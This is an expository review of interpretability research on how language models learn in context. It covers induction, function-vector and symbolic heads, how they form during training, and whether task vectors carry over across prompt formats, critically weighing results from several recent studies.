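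The main results are for Llama 3.1 70B, which solves 95% of these prompts with two examples. A small share of its heads had significant scores, and the three kinds appeared across the layers in the expected order. Their attention patterns also fit the account. For example, retrieval heads attend to the first item of the unfinished line under ABA and to the second under ABB.

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other models. With ten examples, all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had nearly perfect accuracy and significant heads of all three kinds. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads, though some of their heads passed the tests for the other two stages. Passing a test for a later stage therefore doesn't prove that a model has the whole circuit.

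Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has 2 billion. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) also found that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template if its training sequences follow such templates.

### What the heads represent

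Yang and colleagues tested whether the outputs of each kind of head encode roles or tokens. Outputs that encode a role should be similar across prompts with the same role, even when the tokens differ, whereas outputs that encode a token should be similar across prompts with the same token.

| Head outputs | Correlation with role pattern | Correlation with token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
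| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction heads retain some information about the tokens. In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues say the model probably approximates the three stages rather than implementing them exactly. They later trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using one set of tokens, and it was over 98% accurate on different tokens. So part of the output encodes the rule independently of the tokens, although later layers may not use that part.

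Another result makes the word "induction" less apt. A direct analogue of a token induction head would match the preceding item's role instead of its token. Yang and colleagues tested this with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads correlated only weakly with the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29) and more strongly with an item's position in its example (0.63 and 0.73). These heads seem to find the third item in each example mainly by its position.

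To test whether Llama 3.1 70B needs these heads, Yang and colleagues removed each kind in order of score. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the heads for ABA and ABB, but it doesn't show that they are specific to abstract rules, because the researchers didn't test the effect of removing them on any other task.

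The evidence suggests that symbolic induction heads are not simply token induction heads, although Olsson and colleagues had suggested that ordinary induction heads might also do more abstract matching. Across all heads, the correlation between symbolic induction scores and prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens was only 0.11. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two sets of heads are disjoint, which is slightly too strong. Most heads score near zero on both measures, so a weak overall correlation is compatible with a few heads that do both.

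### Are function vector heads symbolic induction heads?

Symbolic induction heads and FV heads are both in middle layers and attend from the end of the prompt to the last item of each example. Yang and colleagues found a correlation between the symbolic induction score and the FV score of 0.82 in the first version of their study and 0.86 in the revised version. They conclude that the two types are essentially the same heads, and that a function vector can be the result of induction over roles.

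That conclusion is too broad, because they computed the FV scores on ABA and ABB prompts, not on tasks like antonyms and capitals. Both scores therefore measure how patching a head at the final position affects the answer under the same two rules, so one would expect them to agree. The correlation shows that the heads carrying these rules also qualify as FV heads for them, but not that the heads Todd and colleagues selected across many tasks perform symbolic induction.

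Yang and colleagues also computed FV scores at the third item of each example instead of at the end. These scores correlated with symbol abstraction scores (0.47) but not with symbolic induction scores (0.06). This suggests that information about the rule arises in the individual examples before the symbolic induction heads gather it, which fits the finding that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum over demonstrations.

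In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel tested the relation by intervening on Gemma 2 2B. For each rule, Wessel built a vector by summing the average outputs of 29 heads on ten-example prompts that the model answered correctly. Wessel used the heads with significant scores in the circuit analysis, not those with the highest FV scores, and they seem to include all three kinds. Wessel then multiplied the vector by 25 and added it at layer 12 to the last position of prompts like "ks ^ ixe ^", which contain no examples. Some runs also zeroed the outputs of the 7 symbolic induction heads or the 9 retrieval heads at that position.

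| Condition | Accuracy, ABA | Accuracy, ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

An averaged vector can't contain the answer, so it must specify which item to repeat, and later components have to look up that item. The large drop without retrieval heads suggests that they do most of this lookup. The vector therefore enters the circuit before retrieval, about where the output of the symbolic induction heads would normally appear.

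The vector fully replaces the output of the symbolic induction heads on ABB but only partly replaces it on ABA, where removing the heads still lowers performance by 21 points. The highest-scoring of these heads are in layers 12 to 17, so they run after the vector has entered the residual stream. They may respond to the vector and strengthen its effect, in which case it acts partly through them as well as replacing their output.

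The model may also have an easier way to solve ABB. In "ks ^ ixe ^", "ixe" follows the first "^", so an ordinary token induction head at the final "^" would promote "ixe", which is the right answer for ABB and the wrong one for ABA. This could explain why ABB has the higher baseline and doesn't need the symbolic induction heads, but Wessel's experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The scaling is a reason for caution, because a vector 25 times its natural size may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce. The vector raised ABA accuracy to only 2% at its natural size and to 55% at ten times that size. The random vector shows that length alone isn't enough, but the experiment is still better evidence of what the later layers can do with a strong signal than of what they normally do.

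### More examples, same heads

Wessel mainly asked how the circuit changes as the prompt gets longer. Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. Over the same range, the patching scores of individual heads grew up to eightfold, while the leading heads stayed largely the same. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, but the order of the leading heads changed more in Qwen3-4B. Wessel concludes that examples amplify an existing circuit rather than recruit new heads.

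The scores include only prompts the model answered correctly, so the one-example scores cover only the minority of ABA prompts on which Gemma's circuit worked. Patching avoids this selection. Wessel patched the outputs of the symbolic induction and retrieval heads from ten-example prompts into prompts with no examples, which raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 8% to 73% on ABB. Given the same unfinished line, Gemma produced the line's first or second item depending on which rule the source prompt followed.

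The source prompts ended with the same unfinished line, so patching the retrieval heads could have copied the answer itself. A stricter test patched only the symbolic induction heads, using source prompts with entirely different tokens. Accuracy rose to 23% on ABA and 37% on ABB in Gemma, and to 39% and 38% in Llama 3.1 8B, from baselines of 1 to 8%. In Qwen3-4B it reached 27% on ABB but only 1% on ABA. The heads carry a rule that transfers to new tokens, but on a prompt without examples that rule is often too weak to determine the answer.

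### Induction over a function

A model can also infer an operation on numbers from examples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Qinyuan Ye, Robin Jia and Xiang Ren studied off-by-one addition, in which the prompt gives "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and the model has to complete "3+3=" with 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. None of the examples in a test prompt contained the right answer, so the models could not copy it.

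Ye and colleagues traced the extra "+1" in Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They found a circuit much like the one for token induction. At each example's answer, previous-token heads attend to the "=" before it. Ye and colleagues think the model has already computed the ordinary sum at that "=", so these heads can detect that "3" appeared where the model predicted "2". At the final "=", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers, pick up this discrepancy and write "+1", whereas a token induction head would copy the answer itself.

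Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary addition prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time, so the intervention removed the off-by-one step without harming ordinary addition. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

Each head writes only part of the function. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs one at a time to prompts like "2=2, 3=", one head promoted the next number up, another promoted all larger digits, and others suppressed the original number or the one below it. The summed outputs of nine heads gave "+1". The original six heads also matter for adding two, for multiple-choice questions with the answer letter shifted by one, and for a cipher that shifts letters by two places. Removing them moved the model back towards the unshifted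 answers, though not completely for the multiple-choice questions and the cipher.

These heads complicate the claim that FV heads perform symbolic induction. Like FV heads, they carry a rule from the examples to the query. But in Llama 2 7B they are in layers 29 to 31, while the FV heads Todd and colleagues identified are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction is a late form of the same mechanism, used when the model must finish one step (the sum) before it can apply the next. If so, the set of heads identified as FV heads depends on the tasks used to select them.

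### How far two rules can support a general claim

Yang and colleagues infer that reasoning in language models depends on learned symbol processing, and that this points towards a resolution of the long dispute between symbolic and neural accounts of cognition. The ABA and ABB rules are weak evidence for such a broad claim because they differ only in whether they repeat the first or the second item. A head that encoded only "first" or "second" would pass the role tests, even if the model had no variables that it could combine in other ways. Wessel likewise describes the task as essentially a table with three columns and a copying step.

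One reply is that the tokens are arbitrary, so even a simple pointer to the first item has to work for tokens the model has never seen together. That is a form of abstraction, and memorized associations can't explain it. But it doesn't show that the model can build more complex rules from the same parts.

Yang and colleagues also extended the patching to two harder tasks. In letter-string analogies, the model might have to turn "i j k" into "i j l", so it can't just copy the last letter. In verbal analogies, it completes lists of synonyms or antonyms, such as "rich : poor" and "fearful : brave" followed by "energetic :". They report the same three stages in both. The letter strings are the stronger evidence, because individual heads' scores on them correlated moderately to highly with their scores on ABA and ABB. In Gemma 2 2B, Wessel found that the same symbolic induction head and the same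 retrieval head had the largest effects on both tasks, although the abstraction heads differed.

The verbal analogies support the general claim less well. Correlations between head scores on these tasks were low or even negative, including between synonyms and antonyms. The answer to "energetic :" is "idle", which isn't in the prompt, so a retrieval head can't copy it. The test for retrieval heads finds any head that carries the answer at the final position, and a model would need such heads to answer correctly by almost any method. The tasks do clearly share an order of steps, in which the model extracts a relation from the examples, moves it to the end of the prompt and then produces an answer. The function vector account of antonyms already describes that order without symbols.

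Off-by-one addition extends the case to arithmetic, but Ye and colleagues claim only one example of function induction, limited to shifts. Their base-8 addition results show how limited it can be. In base 8, an answer differs from the ordinary sum only when a digit carries at 8, so the model has to infer both an adjustment and when to make it. With 32 examples, Gemma-2 9B left the ordinary sum unchanged in 93 of 100 cases that needed no adjustment. But it also left the sum unchanged in 83 of 100 cases where only the last digit needed adjusting, and it failed to adjust both digits in 84 of 100 cases where both needed it.

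## The order in which the heads appear during training

Ablation and patching on finished models show what each kind of head does, but not how it developed. Yin and Steinhardt studied this by computing induction and FV scores at eight publicly released training checkpoints for each of the seven Pythia models.

In all seven models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Pythia models train on about 0.3 trillion tokens, so these steps correspond to roughly 2 billion and 34 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in other models at a similar point, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction scores rise sharply and then level off or fall slightly, while FV scores rise gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve around when induction heads appear, and keeps improving gradually.

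For a while, few-shot accuracy improves in models that have induction heads but hardly any heads with high FV scores. FV heads can't explain this first improvement unless the FV score misses early ones. It might, because a head can score high only if the rest of the model can produce the right answer. Early in training, a head could encode "name the capital" before the model has learned any capitals. The induction score uses random tokens and doesn't require such knowledge, so FV heads may seem to appear later partly because the rest of the model hasn't yet learned the answers.

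Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads. Early in training, many of the eventual FV heads had induction scores similar to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt don't count how many FV heads followed this path, or compare them with heads that became neither kind.

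The absence of FV heads that later turn into induction heads is less informative than it seems. Induction heads form about 15,000 steps before FV scores start to rise, so hardly any head could have been an FV head first. Such a head would have to become an induction head late in training, after induction scores had levelled off.

### Two conjectures about the transition

Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, models learn the simpler mechanism first, and some heads later switch to one that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the trajectories of individual heads and the slightly deeper position of FV heads. It also fits the finding that removing induction heads from the larger trained models does little harm if the strongest FV heads remain. But some FV heads have low induction scores throughout training, and the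 conjecture doesn't explain how those form.

The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. On this view, the heads continue to perform induction, but their induction scores fall because each head's attention weights, which sum to one, are divided among several purposes. This would explain why the two scores are correlated in finished models.

Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still does substantial damage, which is hard to explain if FV heads depend on induction. The 2% cutoff weakens this objection, because many of the FV heads they removed may still have done some induction.

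The two conjectures are also compatible, since the first is mainly about how a head develops during training and the second about what it does by the end. A head could start with induction, then add a second function while still doing some induction.

### Why the order doesn't show dependence

FV heads might be able to form without induction heads, even if every FV head had started as an induction head. Both kinds attend from the final arrow to the labels, so an induction head may need to change only what it writes, which would make it a convenient starting point. Without induction heads, training might have produced the same attention pattern another way.

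The two kinds of head could also share a precursor. Both can use information about the preceding input that is stored at label positions, and earlier heads have to put it there. Olsson and colleagues raised a similar possibility, that a model may learn to chain layers together at about the time induction heads form.

A direct test would be to suppress induction heads throughout training and then measure FV scores, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work. But blocking the induction attention pattern, as Crosbie and Shutova did in trained models, would also block FV heads' access to the labels. If FV heads then failed to form, the cause could be either the missing induction heads or the lost access to the labels.

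Feucht and colleagues computed copying scores at checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept induction heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that they develop from token induction heads. The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

The token copying score measures a head's effect on the output, so the OLMo result is better evidence of early copying than an attention score would be. But the published curves cover only the top four heads of each kind in each model, so they show that a token head can turn into a concept head, but not that concept heads usually start as token heads.

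### Training on extra copying

Sabry and Belz encouraged induction instead of suppressing it, by adding snippets of repeated random tokens to the training text of some models. Depending on the version, the second copy of the tokens came in the same order, in reverse order, or in either order at random. The probability of inserting a snippet before a natural text began at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. The models came in three sizes, and every model of a given size received the same amount of compute, with about 20 training tokens per parameter.

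The snippets brought no clear benefit to few-shot learning and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. When the snippets repeated in the same order, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably strengthened induction heads, but this is doubtful for the largest model. In the two smaller sizes, induction scores peaked two or three layers earlier with snippets, and slightly more heads had positive scores. At 1 billion parameters, the scores peaked earlier in the model trained on natural text, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with 6 in the model trained with same-order snippets. Natural text gave clearly better results on tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection only in the largest model, so that result can't show that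 stronger induction fails to help.

The next table shows how removing heads changed the average score on those tasks, relative to the intact model. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer meant removing one head per layer, because no layer has more than 24 heads.

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Same-order snippets, induction heads removed | Same-order snippets, random heads removed |
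|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The 17% gain from removing random heads suggests that the measurements are noisy, at least in the smallest model, but the greater harm to models trained on natural text appears at every size.

The study shows that adding copying practice does not reliably improve few-shot learning. Models may still need induction, because natural text already gives them induction heads, and extra practice might not help even if induction is useful. The snippets also displaced some natural text, which could have offset a benefit. The study didn't measure FV scores, so it leaves open whether extra induction changes how FV heads form.

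### Phases that a model can skip

Researchers can follow a whole circuit as it forms in a small model. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and a small feed-forward classifier on top. Each of three tasks randomly assigned one of 32 labels to each of 64 kinds of item. A prompt gave four items with their labels under one task, followed by a query item. The query item appeared among the four only by chance, so the model usually had to infer which task applied and recall the query's label under it.

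Accuracy rose in three steps, each with a different attention pattern.

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | From the query to itself | From the query to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | From the query to the labels | From the query to itself |
| 3 | 100% | From each label to its item | From the query to the labels |

In phase 1, the model ignores the demonstrations and guesses among the labels that the query item has under the three tasks. In phase 2, it uses the labels but not the items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain why this helps with a simpler case of two tasks, K items and K labels, where every item in a prompt is different and no two items share a label within a task. The model has two candidate answers. The right one can't be among the four labels shown, because those belong to other items, so if one candidate appears there,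 the other must be correct. The wrong candidate appears with probability 4/(K−1), and otherwise the model has to guess. Its expected accuracy is therefore

4/(K−1) + ½ · (1 − 4/(K−1)) = ½ + 2/(K−1)

This gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the phase 2 attention pattern matched the predictions almost exactly. Accuracy with shuffled labels also rose in phase 2, as expected from a circuit that doesn't use the pairing. A similar circuit may be one reason demonstrations with shuffled labels help language models.

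The final circuit and token induction share a first step, in which an early head brings information about an item to the label that follows it. In the second step, an induction head copies one label, while the final circuit combines information from all the pairs. This partial overlap fits a shared precursor at least as well as it fits one kind of head developing from the other.

The phases also don't always appear. When items of the same kind varied more, which made them harder to memorize, accuracy skipped the phase 2 plateau, and with the most variation it skipped phase 1 too. The final circuit may therefore not need the earlier ones. But a circuit can form without a plateau in accuracy. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose smoothly, although one head still passed through the phase 2 pattern at around step 30,000. So the gradual rise of few-shot accuracy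 in Pythia doesn't rule out abrupt changes in individual heads.

### When symbol abstraction heads form

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) gives better evidence that a model can skip an early stage. Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two items of another. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, the first stage of the three-stage symbolic account, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually transforming the residual stream at the final position.

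To measure how much a model relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the example's third item over 1,000 prompts for each rule. They then added the difference between the two averages at every layer when running new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the other rule's answer. The table shows the flip rate when models first reached 95% accuracy, or at the end of training for those that never generalized.

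| What varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row provides little evidence about symbolic mechanisms in particular, because models trained on very few prompts didn't learn the task at all. The second row is more informative. When every token appeared in only one role during training, the models still answered nearly all ordinary test prompts correctly, but by learning which tokens go with which role. In the last row, the number of rules and the pattern length both change, since the ten rules produce five-item patterns and the two rules produce three-item patterns.

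With a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose, but long after accuracy had levelled off. The models first found a solution based on token statistics and only later a symbolic one. A much smaller model, with two layers and two heads per layer, didn't follow this sequence. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was 96% by the time its accuracy converged, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model. The statistical solution was evidently a shortcut available to the larger model, not a step towards the symbolic one.

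Li and Webb got a 100% flip rate from a network with no attention, so a high flip rate shows that a network has a usable representation of the rule but doesn't identify the component that produces it. They conclude that diverse data matters more than architecture, which holds for this task. But they didn't measure token induction, so their results don't show whether symbol abstraction heads need token induction heads to form first.

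### Strengthening task vectors during training

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on prompts with up to 63 pairs (x, y), where y = w · x and each prompt had its own hidden weights w. In a three-layer model, they stored the state at the last y, called a task vector, and put it into a prompt that contained only a new x. The mean squared error was about 0.25, versus about 1.2 for random predictions. The task vector therefore carried much of the information about the task, but the model did better with the full prompt.

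Deeper models had weaker task vectors. With eight layers, the vector was almost useless, but the model still learned from its examples. Evidently a model can learn in context without a single state that carries the task, at least on problems like this one. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that deeper models spread the task over several layers.

They then added a second training objective, which rewarded the model for answering a new query from the stored state alone. This made the vector work nearly as well as the full prompt when they placed it in a middle or late layer. Ordinary few-shot performance stayed about the same on the training tasks, and it stayed the same or improved on unfamiliar prompts, such as those that switched rules partway through. This suggests that a stronger task vector can make few-shot learning more robust, though the second objective also gave the model extra training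 on each prompt, which might have helped by itself.

The three-layer model developed a task vector when each y in the training prompts came directly after its x. The researchers found no sign of one when they put a separator between x and y, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. They suspect that pretrained language models use the arrow to collect information about the task because they learned its meaning in pretraining, while a model trained from scratch on fixed positions does not need it.

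## Whether a function vector represents the task independently of the prompt's form

Researchers sometimes describe a function vector as the model's representation of the task. That description combines three claims that need separate evidence. For an antonym task, the first is that adding the vector makes the model give opposites in unfamiliar prompts. The second is that every antonym prompt produces the same vector, whether the prompt is a list of word pairs, a multiple-choice quiz or an instruction. The third is that adding the vector makes the answer readable from the model's internal states.

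### Other templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues took vectors from prompts in one template and added them to GPT-J on prompts in 20 other templates, which had different text before and between the inputs and outputs. Over the usual six tasks, average accuracy rose from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled labels and from 6.2% to 40.0% in zero-shot prompts. In the original template, accuracy with the vectors had reached 90.8% and 57.5%. They call the two sets of results similar, but the zero-shot gain is about a third smaller in the new templates. Zero-shot accuracy is also less consistent there, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so the vectors must have worked well in some cases and poorly in others.

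They also tested ordinary sentences. The table shows how often GPT-J produced the antonym of a word x within the next five tokens.

| Sentence to complete | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| A longer passage about looking "x" up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |
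| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence requires a synonym, so the vector can override the text. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier zero-shot results, which count only the first token. Here the model had five tokens to produce the antonym, and the researchers added the vector again at each one.

With the English-French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours". In another example, it gave the French for "link" and then continued the sentence in French. The vector evidently encodes more than "translate this word". This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that patching FV heads can change the output language.

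These tests are good evidence that a function vector can start a task in unfamiliar text. They don't show whether a different template would have produced the same vector, because all the vectors came from one template.

### Scoring heads across formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Gustaw Opiełka, Hannes Rosenbusch and Claire Stevenson compared prompts that demonstrate the same relation in different formats. They used seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. The formats were open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts involving French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice prompts, with 50 prompts for each relation in each format. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

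To score a head, they recorded its output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. They then measured whether the similarity was higher for pairs that share a relation:

RSA(a_{ℓj}) = ρ(S_{ℓj}, D)

S_{ℓj} contains the head's cosine similarities, D is 1 for pairs of prompts with the same relation and 0 otherwise, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. RSA is representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. A head scores high if its output for antonym prompts is similar in every format. It scores near zero if its output depends only on whether the prompt is multiple-choice or open-ended.

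A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, which are not the concept induction heads. The function vectors used for comparison come from the heads with the highest AIE when averaged over all three formats.

In each model, the two selections share at most four of their top 20 heads. The overlap is larger further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, they share 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance, so the two groups aren't completely separate. However, only a few heads have a measurable AIE, so the shared heads lower in the ranking may have little effect on the answer.

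### How different the vectors are

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of format have an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation give nearly orthogonal function vectors. Concept vectors cluster mainly by relation, though they keep some trace of the format.

Part of this contrast arises because concept heads were selected for this property. But the result for function vectors is clear evidence against the claim that every prompt for a task produces the same vector. The function vectors still clustered by format when the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts to require a word, so the difference is not only due to whether the model writes a letter or a word.

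It doesn't follow that the vectors have nothing in common. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part f and a relation part r, where all the parts are orthogonal and f is three times as long as r. Two vectors for different relations in the same format then have a cosine similarity of

|f|² / (|f|² + |r|²) = 9/10 = 0.9

and two vectors for the same relation in different formats have a cosine similarity of

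|r|² / (|f|² + |r|²) = 1/10 = 0.1

These made-up vectors contain the same relation part in every format, but they look nearly orthogonal across formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing them would reveal such a shared part.

A patching experiment on Llama 3.1 70B suggests that function vectors from different prompt formats share some information the model can use. Opiełka and colleagues took each head's average output on multiple-choice prompts and patched it into open-ended English prompts with mismatched example pairs. The strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, and three of the top five heads were also among the top five FV heads. Later layers can therefore use these heads' multiple-choice outputs to answer open-ended prompts. Patching from open-ended English into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect (0.02 at most), perhaps because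 the model must also match its answer to an option. None of the top five concept heads ranked in the top five in any of these tests.

### Steering within and across formats

Opiełka and colleagues compared the effects of the two kinds of vector using prompts with conflicting demonstrations. Three examples show one relation, such as antonyms, and two more show English-French translation. The model usually translates the query. The researchers added a vector for the first relation, scaled up 10 or 15 times, and measured how much this increased the probability of the answer under that relation.

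For the example query "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, the next table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, from antonym vectors extracted in each format.

| Vector | From English prompts | From French prompts | From multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

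The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with an opening bracket. So the function vectors transferred the format along with the relation.

More broadly, function vectors had the larger effect when they came from open-ended English prompts like those in the test, but concept vectors more often kept their effect when they came from another format. Concept vectors from English prompts also made the model produce Spanish antonyms when the test used Spanish words and the competing task was Spanish-English translation.

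This comparison depends on some unusual settings. Each vector uses only one to five heads, compared with 20 to 100 in the Llama models that Todd and colleagues tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, each vector uses just one head. The scaling also strengthens any format signal in a function vector. This could explain why the multiple-choice vector promotes a bracket, even though patching in the same kind of head at its normal strength helps the model give open-ended answers.

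Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without demonstrations. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, whereas function vectors can introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the heads that drive few-shot performance are largely different from those that represent relations abstractly.

A follow-up, *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), makes that division less sharp. It tested 17 models on patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The study set heads to zero in order of their patching or RSA scores and compared the accuracy loss with that from removing random heads. The extra loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for FV heads and 20.7 points for concept heads. Removing concept heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones in all 17 models.

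Heads that represent a pattern abstractly therefore seem to contribute to performance, and patching one head at a time may underestimate their contribution. But the loss from removing concept heads peaked only after Pinier and colleagues had removed 19.5% of all heads, far more than a concept vector contains. Some of the removed heads may also be FV heads.

### Vectors from instructions

The instruction "Provide the capital city for the given country" specifies the same task as a list of countries and their capitals. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both instructions and lists of examples on about 50 tasks. A larger model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so their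 uninformative prompts contained random tokens, text from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks.

In the best models, instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked better in models that had been post-trained to follow instructions. In some base models, vectors from the post-trained version worked much better than the base model's own. Those base models can evidently respond to a task signal that they don't produce well from an instruction.

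The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and post-trained versions. Random selection would give less than one, so the two mechanisms overlap but mostly use different heads.

The uninformative prompts may account for some of this difference. With demonstrations, heads that encode only the answer's category tend to get low FV scores, because the shuffled demonstrations still show that category. Wikipedia text doesn't show it, so the same heads could score well with instructions.

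Davidson and colleagues also selected heads using one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and combined them with outputs recorded on the other. Accuracy always fell, but it usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations. So the heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and the heads that matter most for demonstrations seem less useful for instructions.

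In three of the four main models, adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. Adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention and isn't evidence that the two vectors carry complementary information. The experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

### Steering without a readable answer

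The single-author preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens. Each of its vectors is the average residual-stream state on few-shot prompts minus the average on zero-shot prompts, rather than a sum of selected heads. The study covers 12 tasks, with eight templates per task, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Testing each template's vector on the task's other templates gives 4,032 ordered pairs across all tasks and models.

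Most vectors transferred well between templates. In the base Llama model, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% within a template and 74.4% across templates. The largest drop was on English-Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Every template names the task, as in "The opposite of x is", so the vector might mainly make the model answer immediately. This makes the results weaker evidence of portability than the tests by Todd and colleagues.

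Nadaf counted a task as decodable if, at some layer, the logit lens's top ten tokens included the first token of the right answer for more than 10% of queries, and as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both decodable and steerable, three were only decodable, and ten were only steerable. For the capitals task in the base Llama model, steering accuracy reached 88.0%, while the lens's top-ten rate reached 5.6%.

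That comparison used the lens on states without the vector, so it doesn't show what steering does to those states. Nadaf then applied the lens to steered states, and how often it showed the answer depended on the model and the task. For capitals in the base Llama model, it still showed the answer in at most 7.8% of cases. For object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the figure from 1.2% to 91.8%.

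The Llama figures are hard to reconcile. At the last layer, the logit lens should give the model's own next-token probabilities, so if the steered model usually names the capital next, the lens should show it too. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short output, up to five tokens long for most tasks, while the lens counted as correct only if it showed the answer's first token as the next token. The steering rule is especially lenient when the task is to give a word's first letter, because an output that repeats the word could pass.

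Nadaf repeated the test with a tuned lens, and 13 of 14 gaps remained. The main comparison has ten gaps, and the other four probably come from scoring one task differently. This tuned lens only rescales and shifts each dimension separately, so it can't correct for information that is spread differently across dimensions. It also wouldn't fix a mismatch in scoring.

In a further check, a small neural network trained to read the answer from unsteered states succeeded in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five involve object colours. In those three, a control network trained on randomly reassigned answers did at least as well, so the check can't show whether the states contain information about the answer.

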